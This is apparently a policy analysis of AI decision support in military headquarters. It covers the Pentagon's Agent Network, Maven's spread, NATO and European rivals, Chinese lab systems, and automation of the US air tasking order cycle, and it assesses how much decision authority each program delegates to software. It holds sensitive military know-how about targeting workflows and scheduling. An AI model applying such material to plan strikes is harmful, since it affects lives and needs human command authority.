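The department launched Agent Network on June 25, 2026, two weeks before the deadline for a first demonstration, but the announcement does not mention a demonstration. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents should turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. The Chief Digital and AI Office runs the project with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The project builds on Palantir's work on Maven and uses orchestration software from Lumbra, a newer company led by veterans and former intelligence professionals.

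Suppose a satellite image shows a missile launcher leaving its base and a radio intercept is consistent with that. Under the old routine, two analysts each notice one of these, and somebody eventually puts them together in a briefing. At level 3, an agent that reads both feeds could connect them at once and show the commander three options: keep watching, move ships out of range, or prepare a strike. The promised seconds are the time the software needs to produce the options, and the announcement gives no figure for how long a commander needs to judge them.

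It does give an assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". For strikes, this rules out level 5 but not level 4, since a strike that a human approves with a click is not autonomous.

"Select" is harder to pin down. If agents reduce 500 detections to three options, they also decide which 497 the commander will not see, which is a kind of selecting in ordinary English. The department presumably means the final choice of what to hit. In that sense the assurance is accurate but rather narrow, because much of the influence over the final choice comes from drawing up the list.

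Much of a headquarters' work involves no target. For example, an agent with permission to redirect surveillance drones might send one to look at a suspected launcher and leave a mountain road unwatched for two hours. The agent has not selected or struck a target, but the next set of options will include the launcher and nothing from the road, and the commander may never learn that the road was unwatched. Similarly, an agent that sends the week's fuel to one airfield makes some operations possible and delays others before anyone has proposed them.

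The announcement gives no sign that Agent Network's agents do either of these things. The words about "every decision" could be read to cover them, but a commander can be in charge of a decision by setting limits for the software beforehand, which is level 5. The department wrote a specific exclusion for targets but only the general phrase for sensors, fuel, spare parts and the movement of units, so an outside reader can't tell whether a person approves each action.

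The June announcement also describes the project differently than Hegseth did in January. He put campaign planning first, but the announcement omits both that and "kill chain execution" and lists battle management, decision support and targeting. The project may have narrowed as its builders learned what they could deliver, or the press office may have preferred to talk about options rather than execution. These two documents don't show which. For anyone interested in the operational level, the omission of campaign planning is the larger change, because finding targets faster is quite different from planning a campaign.

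Pacific and European Commands were also meant to be the first to use Thunderforge. Their staffs may therefore have agents from two programs, one for criticizing plans and one for watching for targets. The Agent Network announcement does not mention Thunderforge or explain how the two would work together. Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, is not among the partners.

Stanley called Agent Network "warfighting AI at operational scale". Elsewhere the announcement uses the future tense. The new capability "will transform" targeting, and the department will test it "throughout development and fielding". Stanley's phrase is therefore best read as an ambition. The announcement does show that three commands had agreed to take part, and it shows which assurance the department wanted to give the public.

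Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an intelligence security official in the department who was not part of Agent Network and had concerns about agents more generally. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is one unnamed person's view, paraphrased by the reporter, but official policy gives reason to take it seriously. Hegseth wants a playbook for making agents quickly, and Maven already includes tools that let users set up their own assistants. If one Maven user in a hundred built a single agent, there would be about a thousand of them, each with its own instructions and permissions, and none would be covered by an assurance about Agent Network.

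### Users and accounts by late 2026

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior official in the department's research and engineering office, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September 22. Mazol linked the recent growth to the war with Iran. The figures give limited support for that link, because the number of users grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. The war may have sustained an existing trend.

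None of these figures comes with a definition of "user", which could mean someone who builds target lists in Maven all day or someone who logged in once for a class. The software now also holds troop records and the status of supplies, so a user may work on neither targeting nor plans. The count will become even harder to interpret because the Marine Corps has, since October 1, offered accounts to authorized personnel at every level of the commands its program covers (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The order permits marines to use Maven but does not set a delegation level for any task, and it could add thousands of users without changing how any headquarters plans.

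Progress on Maven's new status is also hard to follow. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the program. Its sources cautioned that the department had disclosed very little about Maven's progress beyond scattered deployments. A Pentagon official did not answer directly when asked whether every combatant command could get the latest technology through Maven. Eight days before Feinberg's September deadline, Harper still described the change as an order and did not report that it was complete.

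At the same event, Stanley said the department is good at tactical uses of AI but has not learned to connect its supply and logistics data all the way back to the factory, a problem he was now working on. Work had also started at Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies around the world. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical specialists who sat with the command's operators during the war with Iran prototyped dozens of apps, and that the command's projects include AI bots. The command does much of the work that Agent Network's assurance about targets does not cover. Tools that specialists build on the spot can also be in use before any contract or memo mentions them.

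## What other governments have bought and announced

NATO and Ukraine run shared data platforms in their headquarters. France and Germany are still choosing suppliers, and Britain is building a targeting network. The Chinese and South Korean work that outsiders can examine is mostly laboratory systems and published designs. The delegation levels in the table are estimates, as they were for the American documents.

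| Program and status | Date, buyer and supplier | Stated function | Stated human role | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Maven: fielded | March 2025; NATO's communications agency; Palantir | Intelligence, targeting, planning | None in the purchase notice | 1 to 3; 4 unclear |
| France, Arcadia: in trials | First contracts due by end of 2026; procurement agency; several suppliers | Links command posts and their data | Not specified | Unclear |
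| France, Berthier: in use | Date not given; built by the army | Summarizes, retrieves, helps draft courses of action | Commanders decide | 1 and 2 |
| Germany, data platform: shortlist | Deployment planned from 2027; armed forces; no supplier yet | Combines military data | Not specified | Unclear |
| Britain, Digital Targeting Web: in development | Announced 2025; defense ministry; several suppliers | Connects sensors, commanders and weapons | General policy requires human involvement suited to the context | 3, probably 4 |
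| Ukraine, Delta: fielded | Government approval 2023; defense ministry; built with volunteers | Shared picture of the battlefield | Officers plan and give orders | Mainly 1 |
| China, virtual commander: laboratory | Published 2024; a military college; built in-house | Replaces a senior commander in simulated wars | None during a game | 5, in simulation only |
| South Korea, planning architecture: design on paper | Published 2026; no buyer | Automates course-of-action planning | Commander receives support | 3 |

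### NATO's version of Maven

NATO finalized its purchase of Palantir's Maven AI on March 25, 2025. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the procurement took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. The notice lists planning and targeting among the uses and mentions large language models, but does not state who approves their output. The maximum value of the American contract is public, but NATO did not disclose the price of its own, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

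Getting the software into NATO's headquarters took longer than buying it. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), the alliance's exercise center in Norway, reported that NATO first used it in an exercise in May 2025 and trained more than 100 people that August. By March 2026 it was running at SHAPE and at the joint force command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, and a third command, Norfolk, was due to receive it. Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

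Three months later, on June 22, 2026, NATO's version of Maven reached "full technical operational capability". The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) explains that the system had met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements and that NATO's security board had cleared it for the classified network. "Technical" means that the software works as ordered, though staffs may still be learning how to use it. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* omits the word and reports "full operational capability". It also quotes a count of more than 10,000 users from Arnel David, the American colonel who directs the project, but as with the Pentagon's figures, nobody has defined what counts as a user.

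The clearest public example of automation in NATO's version comes from exercises, where the software automated scriptwriting and the opposing force's responses. Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) likewise describes the platform as central to a project that helps training teams design and control exercises. This work is useful, and mistakes in it have minor consequences, but it gives little indication of how much a planner at Brunssum delegates to the software when preparing a real operation.

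Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly with one another and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. This is close to level 5, but Lubecke was describing where land warfare is heading. His remark does not show that any NATO headquarters has set up its software this way.

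He also described a safeguard that already works. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag in the file keeps the image out of the targeting workflow, so an officer who has forgotten the condition or never knew of it cannot break it by accident. In this respect the tag is better than an approval step, which relies on someone paying attention. But someone still has to attach the tag, and it doesn't verify that the remaining images show the right building.

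Findings about the American Maven may not apply to NATO's version. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of staff of the French Army, said the NATO version has different databases and functions and "certainly not the same performance", according to FIE-UNDEF's *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a reprint of a June 2026 Defense News report. Justel was promoting a French alternative at the time, but his point about databases is plausible because NATO's 32 members decide separately what to share.

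### France and Germany want their own

The French alternative is Arcadia, a command system that grew out of Artemis, a military data project begun in 2022. The army developed Arcadia with Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus. It tried the system in exercises in Romania and France, then took it to a NATO interoperability exercise in Poland in June 2026. Two months earlier, General Benoît Desmeulles, the commander of France's 1st Army Corps, had described the planned system as "the equivalent of Maven" in an interview for *France readies AI-powered combat data management similar to US Maven* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

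France has yet to buy most of it. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the procurement agency, expected to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027, according to a November Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, says it will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027. Both dates can be right if the first version goes to a few units for trials. La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) puts the program's cost in the billions of euros and names Systematic and ChapsVision as Thales's competitors for the work.

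Arcadia differs from Maven mainly in where the data sits. Justel described Maven as centralized, while Arcadia will connect every command post to servers in the field, so that a post that loses its link can keep working with the data it has. This makes sense for an army that expects an enemy to jam its networks and bomb its headquarters, but it also makes approvals harder to coordinate. If two command posts lost contact for six hours, an officer in each could approve a plan that uses the same forty trucks. Both approvals would be sound given what each officer could see, and the conflict would appear only when the servers reconnected. The audit trail would also be split between the two posts. Justel described how the data would survive, but not how the system would settle such conflicts.

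Berthier, a smaller program, has the clearest delegation level of the French programs. It is a language model that the army built for staff officers and is named after Napoleon's chief of staff. Justel says it condenses information, retrieves operational data and helps draft courses of action, while commanders make the decisions, which puts it at levels 1 and 2. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, also lists planning naval missions and drafting arms contracts among the uses of the ministry's partnership with Mistral. Comand AI, a French start-up, promises much more. Opexnews reports that its Prevail software is supposed to make military decisions four times faster and generate operation plans in minutes.

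Germany is at an earlier stage. It wants to deploy a platform for combining military data from 2027 and has shortlisted a handful of products, none of them Palantir's, according to one unnamed person cited by Reuters. That person said the candidates would not match Palantir but should deliver about 80% of what Germany needs within a year, without explaining what the other 20% was. Lacking some convenient displays would do little harm, but without connections to other systems, officers would have to retype data for some time.

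Rommen's *NATO drills* (2026) reports that Thomas Daum, the head of Germany's cyber defense, objected to Palantir by calling it "simply inconceivable" for now to give industry staff access to the national database. Taken literally, his objection also covers a German supplier's engineers, so the military would have to run its own software. It has no bearing on how much the software may do by itself. The German supplier Helsing has offered the German brigade in Lithuania an early version of its new intelligence software, Clarity, within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). A brigade is a tactical formation, so even a successful trial there would be only indirect evidence about campaign planning.

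### Britain and Ukraine

In its June 2025 Strategic Defence Review, Britain promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, due to be delivered in 2027. The network is meant to let any suitable weapon act on what any sensor finds. In the defense ministry's example, a ship or a satellite detects a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation disables it. The ministry wants to both make and carry out targeting decisions faster, which suggests that level 4 is part of the plan.

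The ministry's partnership with Palantir, announced in September 2025, covers decision-making, military planning and targeting. Its headline figure of up to £1.5 billion is the amount Palantir said it would invest in Britain, not the price of a headquarters system. French officers who had talked with the British said in June 2026 that the concept was well established but that Britain did not yet have all the technology. They also said Britain was discussing how to connect its system to Maven. France hopes to sell Arcadia to its neighbors, so there is reason for some caution about the officers' assessment of the British system.

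Volunteers started Ukraine's Delta, which has now been used through years of war. The government formally approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. Headquarters use Delta mainly as a shared map. It shows reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops, so officers at different levels plan from the same picture. Separate tools coordinate drone missions and recognize vehicles in video. The map is at level 1 because an officer who sees a column of trucks on it still has to decide what the column means and order someone to act. Maven is also widely used in Ukraine, according to Reuters, so a Ukrainian staff's speed cannot be credited to Delta alone.

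### China: laboratory, tender and field

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write of Ukraine's "adoption" of Delta but of China's "experimentation" with decision-support systems. The best-known Chinese experiment is a virtual commander at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, which the South China Morning Post described in June 2024, citing a paper in a Chinese journal of command and simulation. Large computer wargames need someone to play the supreme commander, but the generals who could do so have little time, so the software plays the role and makes decisions without human intervention. Its designers gave it an adjustable personality and limited its memory so that it forgets things as a person would.

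This is level 5 within the game, but the researchers kept it in the laboratory, and the Communist Party reserves command of real forces for people it appoints. A simulated general is useful for training staffs and testing plans, but it would become a headquarters agent only if someone connected its decisions to real units.

In a second laboratory result, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison is hard to interpret because no staff would examine 10,000 scenarios; officers discard most of them at once. The count also doesn't show whether the scenarios the software rated highest were any good.

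Procurement notices show what Chinese units want to buy. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These cover every military use, from maintenance to drones, so far fewer were for headquarters systems. An award is better evidence than a journal article because a buyer has committed money, but the winner may deliver late or deliver something the staff does not use. China has long fielded a networked command platform that links its headquarters, but the platform predates language models, and its existence is not evidence that agents now work on it.

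### South Korea's published design

Public evidence from South Korea shows a design but no purchase. Park and colleagues, whose architecture divides the planning steps among different models, favor automation because the forces are shrinking while the areas they have to cover are growing. They also want different wargaming models for different levels of command, which is sensible because a corps commander and a battalion commander need different amounts of detail. They describe existing planning systems as fragmented and note that few public evaluations cover the whole process from mission analysis to a chosen plan. Two of them are government insiders, so their complaint about missing evaluations deserves some weight, though it may also reflect what they were free to publish.

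### Whether rivals force the pace

These programs' documents and spokesmen seldom cite the headquarters systems of likely enemies. This suggests that competition is not the main motive, though officials often use it to justify haste in military AI. NATO's purchase notice refers to the modern battlefield but names no adversary's program. Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that some of the most combat-experienced soldiers in the world are in hostile countries, but he was concerned about their experience of a new kind of war, which an alliance of 32 countries could offset by sharing its data.

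French officers constantly cite Maven, an American program. Arcadia "is our response to Maven", Justel said. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) quotes the chief of the French defense staff as saying that France can rely on neither China nor the United States for control of data. Bertrand Rondepierre, who directs the French ministry's AI agency, defined sovereignty in an interview with the ministère des Armées as mastery of the technology by people who can also develop it. The Dutch government uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years.

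Competitive pressure in Europe is therefore largely pressure to own the software, which can even slow progress. Germany is prepared to accept a less capable product, and France failed to get European money for Arcadia because the project looked too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). Fear of depending on a supplier also gives a government no particular reason to move from level 3 to level 4. Secret threat assessments may well contain other reasons, which officials would be least likely to reveal in public documents.

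China fits the race argument better, since its military writers have followed American programs closely for years. They were also very interested in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because Go resembles a contest between commanders. But some analysts of the Chinese military think internal politics matters more. The Party wants control from the top, and senior leaders doubt their own officers. For a decade the military press has complained of the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Leaders who believe this are attracted to software that drafts plans for a weak staff or lets a higher headquarters watch a lower one, whatever the Americans are doing.

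The virtual commander fits this view, because its builders gave it full authority only inside a game. But a shortage of generals for wargames would also explain that design, and most armies would refuse to let software command real troops. Rivalry may explain why China spends money on such systems, while distrust may explain who gets to use them. Tenders could help show which motive is stronger. If it is control, the money should go first to higher headquarters and to tools for monitoring subordinates. A count of all AI contracts cannot show whether it does.

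## Air operations centers and the air tasking order

An air operations center is the headquarters that plans and directs an air campaign. Its main product is the air tasking order, a daily order that assigns aircraft, weapons, times and targets. The US military publishes the timetable for producing this order, so outsiders can examine each stage of the work, whereas purchase notices seldom reveal which parts of a staff's work the buyer wants software to do. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, examines the stages and proposes software for most of them. The Air Force has spent more than fifteen years trying to replace the software its planners use, which suggests that such proposals can be slow to become working tools.

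### The 72-hour cycle

Planning for each day's flying starts 72 hours before it begins. This timetable goes back to the Vietnam War and remains in joint doctrine from 2018 and an Air Force manual from 2024. Because the air operations center issues a new air tasking order every day, it has about three orders in preparation while crews fly a fourth. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between the commander's guidance and the strike.

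The timings and proposals in the table come from *Beyond Targeting*, and the last column is partly inference.

| Stage | Hours before execution | What people do now | What software could do | What stays a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Strategists turn the commander's aims into a directive for the air campaign | The study leaves this stage aside | What the campaign should achieve |
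| Target nomination | 60 to 36 | Staffs propose and rank targets in spreadsheets and slides | Keep one current list for all commands and make the slides from it | Which targets matter most and which to leave alone |
| Weapon matching | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Planners pick weapons for each target and contact squadrons about unusual loads | Show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available | The weapon, the intended damage and the tactics |
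| Allocation | 48 to 18; master air attack plan due at about 24 | Planners fit aircraft, tankers and escorts to the missions | Generate and revise the whole schedule | What to give up when there is not enough of something |
| Production | 18 to 12 | Planners turn the plan into detailed instructions for every flight | Fill in the details and draft the documents | Final review and approval |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Crews fly and the center deals with surprises | Combine reports into a shared picture, as existing tools already do | Whether to divert or cancel a mission |
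| Assessment | During and after execution | Analysts estimate the damage from images and mission reports | Process the reports faster | Whether the strike achieved its purpose |

The staff locks the target list 36 hours before execution. Until then, most of the work happens in Excel and PowerPoint. At practically every command that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco visited or spoke with, somebody joked that Microsoft Office was the primary weapon system. Commands often keep separate copies of their files, partly because of classification and poor connections, and the copies stop matching. If new intelligence moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an outdated spreadsheet may still send an aircraft to bomb it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mostly propose a shared, current database, which is level 1 on the delegation scale, with some drafting of slides at level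 2. Maven already does this for Army artillery.

Weapon matching is harder to hand over to an AI agent. Squadrons don't know days ahead exactly which aircraft will be fit to fly, so they promise the center a set number of flights a day, each with a general-purpose load. Planners match targets to those flights and leave the detailed planning to the squadron. A target that needs an unusual weapon requires a round of calls, and sometimes another squadron has to take it.

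Software could show both sides what is available, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that it could reliably choose the weapons and plan the tactics, which they think still requires experienced people. They report no test of this, and the Air Force's own trials of AI on battle-management problems are more direct evidence. Their doubt is still reasonable, because the choice depends on how much damage the commander wants, what is near the target and which air defenses the crew will face.

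Producing the air tasking order looks like the easiest stage to automate, and software already does part of it. The Air Force's old planning system generates the order from the master air attack plan, along with an airspace control order and a set of special instructions. Someone still has to settle call signs, radio frequencies, transponder codes, and which tanker each aircraft meets, where, and for how much fuel. This work is methodical, dull and easy to get wrong. The two orders have rigid formats meant for machines, but the special instructions are read by pilots, so a language model could help write them. It could also prepare versions that leave out what a particular ally is not allowed to see.

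### Why a late target upsets the whole plan

*Beyond Targeting* gives a firsthand account of how this timetable repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, the American commander, during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Franks wanted to hit a couple of dozen targets that were already on file and had suddenly become urgent. There were too many for the few aircraft on alert, and it was too late to swap them for less important ones in the next day's order, so they had to wait three or four days.

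The main obstacle was allocation, a scheduling problem in which planners have limited resources, a list of tasks and rules about who can do what and when. They want the best plan that breaks none of the rules, but one change can upset the rest of the plan.

A center has three targets, four aircraft that can each fly once, and one tanker with enough fuel for three refuelings. All four aircraft can carry ordinary bombs. Aircraft 1, 2 and 3 can carry heavy bombs, and aircraft 3 and 4 can carry radar-homing missiles.

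| Target | Aircraft needed | Refuelings needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | One with radar-homing missiles | 1 | None |
| Bridge | Two with heavy bombs | 2 | Someone must destroy the radar first |
| Fuel depot | One with ordinary bombs | 0 | None |

There are twelve ways to divide four aircraft into a pair for the bridge and one each for the radar and the depot, but only four of those ways stay within the limits on weapons. If the planners send aircraft 1 and 2 to the bridge, 3 to the depot and 4 to the radar, they use every aircraft and all the tanker's fuel.

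Thirty hours before execution, after the list has closed, the commander asks to strike a missile launcher instead of the depot. The launcher needs one aircraft with ordinary bombs. It is about as far away as the bridge, so that aircraft has to refuel, and it is also behind the radar. One target replaces another and the number of aircraft stays at four, so the request looks harmless. To check the fuel, count each target as 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if it does not:

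radar + (2 × bridge) + launcher ≤ 3

The new plan needs four refuelings, one more than are available. The radar has to stay on the target list, because no aircraft can reach the launcher unless the radar is destroyed. Striking the radar and the launcher takes two of the three refuelings, and the bridge needs two, so the bridge must be dropped. That frees two aircraft, one of which can fly to the launcher while aircraft 3 bombs the depot as before. The best available plan therefore gives up the bridge rather than the depot, which the commander had offered to give up for the launcher.

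Aircraft 1 also needs different bombs, and its crew has to study a new target. The tanker's refueling times change. The escorts that were going to protect two aircraft at the bridge must now meet one aircraft at a different place and time, and they may need fuel too. The center could borrow a second tanker from another mission, but it would then have to replan that mission.

A real air tasking cycle has hundreds of targets. Even with only 20 aircraft and 20 missions that need one aircraft each, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them. Scheduling software avoids trying them all by discarding whole groups of plans at once, either because they break a limit or because they cannot beat the best plan found so far. FedEx, UPS and Amazon use algorithms to reschedule deliveries throughout the day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the air tasking problem mathematically the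 same, with weapons as the packages and bases as the warehouses.

The comparison with a delivery company works well for feasibility, because software can apply rules such as "radar first" and quickly check whether a late target fits. It works less well for deciding which plan is best. A delivery company can express most of its aims in money and time, but someone in the headquarters has to decide how many depots a bridge is worth, and the answer may change overnight. People also supplied the numbers in the table, and an experienced planner might ask whether one aircraft could damage the bridge enough, or whether the tanker could fly closer to the enemy so that everyone needs less fuel. A scheduler that treats "two aircraft" as fixed will never suggest using one. Weak weapon matching therefore limits the schedule, however good the algorithm is.

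### What better software might save

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a schedule in minutes. They think allocation, including review and revisions, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. Production would take only as long as officers needed to review and approve the documents. These are estimates for a system that does not exist. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force majors, Kevin Conner, Paul Lambertson and Matthew Roberson. The 2024 manual gives about the same timeline, but a manual is weak evidence of how long planners take with newer tools.

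According to the study, software would also speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours, but this figure apparently adds together stages that overlap. The steps run from 60 hours before execution to 12 hours before, which is 48 hours. The remaining 24 are the 12 hours of guidance at the start and the 12 hours between the finished order and the start of flying. Even if software completed its steps instantly, a center would still need 24 hours unless it also shortened those two periods.

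Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want a set of narrow tools to do this work, and they dismiss the idea of a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" that handles everything. Language models would do small jobs, such as preparing versions of an order for allies, while conventional algorithms would do the scheduling. Hallucination may become less of a problem as models improve. A more lasting reason to prefer narrow tools is that a separate program can check a finished schedule against every rule and prove that no tanker is in two places at once, but nobody can check a model's general impression of a good plan that way. An agent could still be used with this approach if it called a scheduling program as one of its tools and left the program to work out the schedule.

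Neither would help if the data were missing. In an example from the study, a target requires four long-range JASSM-ER cruise missiles. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots are free. The software would assign them, but it cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile unless someone has entered their qualifications. Planners now find out by asking the squadron. Units keep these records in their own files, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider getting access to them a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

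### From the old system to KRADOS

The Theater Battle Management Core System is the program that turns a plan into an air tasking order. Lockheed Martin developed it in the late 1990s, and the Air Force began using it at its Middle East center in 2000 and 2001. The Air Force treats all the software in a center as a single weapon system, called Falconer, and the fielded version is Increment 10.1.

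Increment 10.2 was meant to replace 10.1 but never did. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, approved a test plan for it in fiscal 2010. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, the Air Force first relied on contractors for the upgrade, then moved much of the work to its own programmers and now calls it Block 20. That new effort began in 2017. Increment 10.1 was still the fielded version in February 2026.

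The main product of Kessel Run, an Air Force software factory, is the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), a group of linked applications that planners open like a website. One of them, Jigsaw, plans tanker flights, and another, Slapshot, plans fighter and bomber missions. Because the two share data, a planner arranging F-15 flights can see which tankers are available. Colonel Frederick Coleman, then the commander of the 609th Air Operations Center at Al Udeid in Qatar, recalled that a misplaced comma in the old system could crash everything.

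The 609th received a trial version of KRADOS in December 2020 and first used it operationally in May 2021. Volpe's *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally* reported that the center used it for the master air attack plan and that Coleman was still looking forward to working without the old system. Despite its headline, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* explains that the center had not yet produced an order with KRADOS. Coleman expected the suite to be fully operational in about a year.

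On November 20, 2022, after eighteen months of work, Kessel Run replaced the old system at the 609th. For the first time, the center built its orders, and crews flew them, without the old system. AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, announced the change and quoted Colonel Rich Lopez, who led Kessel Run: "Are we done? Not even close." The next major task was the center in Hawaii, where the pace and type of operations are different.

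KRADOS automates work that planners used to do by hand or in separate programs, but they still build the order with it, so it is not an agent. It is mostly at level 2, perhaps level 3 in tanker planning, which AFCENT says the suite can "optimize".

GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run's New Software* gives the best-known figure for the speed of KRADOS. Certain steps in planning the two orders took two or three hours with KRADOS, compared with eight before. The article is based on an interview with Lopez and does not identify the steps or give the size of the orders. A saving of five or six hours is plausible when planners no longer copy data between programs. The figure covers only part of the process at one center, so it cannot be applied to the whole 72-hour cycle. It suggests that the 2005 figures for allocation may be too high for a center that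 uses KRADOS.

### What independent testers found

DOT&E's fiscal 2022 *Air Operations Center* entry covers a two-day assessment at a working center in September 2022, two months before the switch. Block 20, which includes KRADOS, produced an error-free air tasking order for daily operations in the Central Command region. This is the strongest public evidence that the software works, and it comes from an office with no stake in selling it. But the assessment was too short to show how the software performs near its maximum load, and Block 20 could not yet support all major combat scenarios. The Air Force expected to deliver a mature version to the eight other centers in late fiscal 2024.

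The Block 20 software for air operations centers had still not undergone an operational test as of fiscal 2024. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* entry for that year records that testers watched two usability assessments and a major exercise, none of which counted as an operational test. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the software was effective and had not approved a test strategy for it. Nobody did a cyber assessment of Block 20 that year. The Air Force considered Increment 10.1 the only version ready for operational testing.

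According to DOT&E's fiscal 2020 *Air Operations Center* entry, the Air Force planned to run full tests once Block 20 could replace the old version. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E noted, it put testing off again until it had released better capabilities. Running an expensive test on software known to be incomplete makes little sense. But the 609th had already stopped using the old system for its daily orders, so one center was relying on software that the Air Force did not consider ready for a full test. Frequent releases let Kessel Run fix what planners complain about, but planners working on quiet days are unlikely to discover what fails when the number of missions triples.

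### The next-generation center

On February 18, 2026, Kessel Run announced another program, the Next-Generation Air Operations Center. Kessel Run wants AI to speed up decisions, tools that combine data from many sources, better cybersecurity and software designed for the cloud. The announcement does not mention Block 20, so Air & Space Forces Magazine inferred that the program may be separate from it. SAIC's $374 million contract to maintain and modernize the current centers expires in summer 2027, which gives the Air Force a reason to hurry.

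| Planned step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | February 2026 | Posted February 26 |
| Talks with industry | March 2026 | Replies due March 20; two rounds of questions and answers by May |
| Draft request for proposals | August 2026 | Unclear |
| Final request for proposals | November 2026 | Unclear |
| Contract award | June 2027 | Still ahead |

The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information* (2026) kept to the schedule, but the dates after it became less firm. In May, Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026) described the effort as in its early stages, with no procurement timeline, and the Air Force was still considering every type of contract. A version of the notice dated May 28 still only asked for information. An award in June 2027 remains possible but becomes less likely the later the final request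 for proposals comes out.

Defense One also reports that the software must run on secret networks and keep working when a center loses its connection. The second requirement matters because the suite runs in the cloud, and an enemy with long-range missiles would attack both the headquarters and its links. The published requirements do not specify how much of the order the AI should plan by itself, and the Air Force has not released the statement of need.

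### How near a fully automated order is

Software has generated the air tasking order as a document for about 25 years. It also seems close to filling in the details automatically, because the rules are strict and a computer can check the result. Automatic allocation is probably feasible with known methods, at level 3 of the delegation scale. No public evidence shows that any center allocates automatically for a whole day's order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list seven tools that the Air Force has developed, bought or tried for this kind of work. As far as they could tell, only KRADOS was connected to live data in real centers, and none of the seven managed the whole cycle.

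A fully automated order would also require software that can match weapons to targets and has current records of every aircraft, crew and bomb. AI models are improving fast enough that the doubts about weapon matching may not last. But even with better models, squadrons would still have to enter their pilots' qualifications, and Block 20 would still need the operational test it had not had by the end of fiscal 2024. On this evidence, software that proposes a center's schedules could arrive within a few years of a next-generation contract, but automating the whole process from guidance to takeoff is much further off.

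Coleman thought in 2021 that people would also stay because a commander who has to make the decision needs expert advice. He mocked the idea that one person could someday write the order in a Starbucks. If a program has already checked that every tanker and frequency is free, the experts can use the hours before approval to ask whether the bridge was the right thing to give up, and whether it really takes two aircraft.

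## Timed trials with planning staffs and models

Experiments can test whether software would give air planners more time to think. Since 2025 the Air Force has run a series of them, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Army's staff college has timed students with and without AI agents, and Scale AI advertises a trial in which planning teams worked 36% faster. All three organizations report time savings, but how much an outsider can check varies a good deal.

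### The DASH trials

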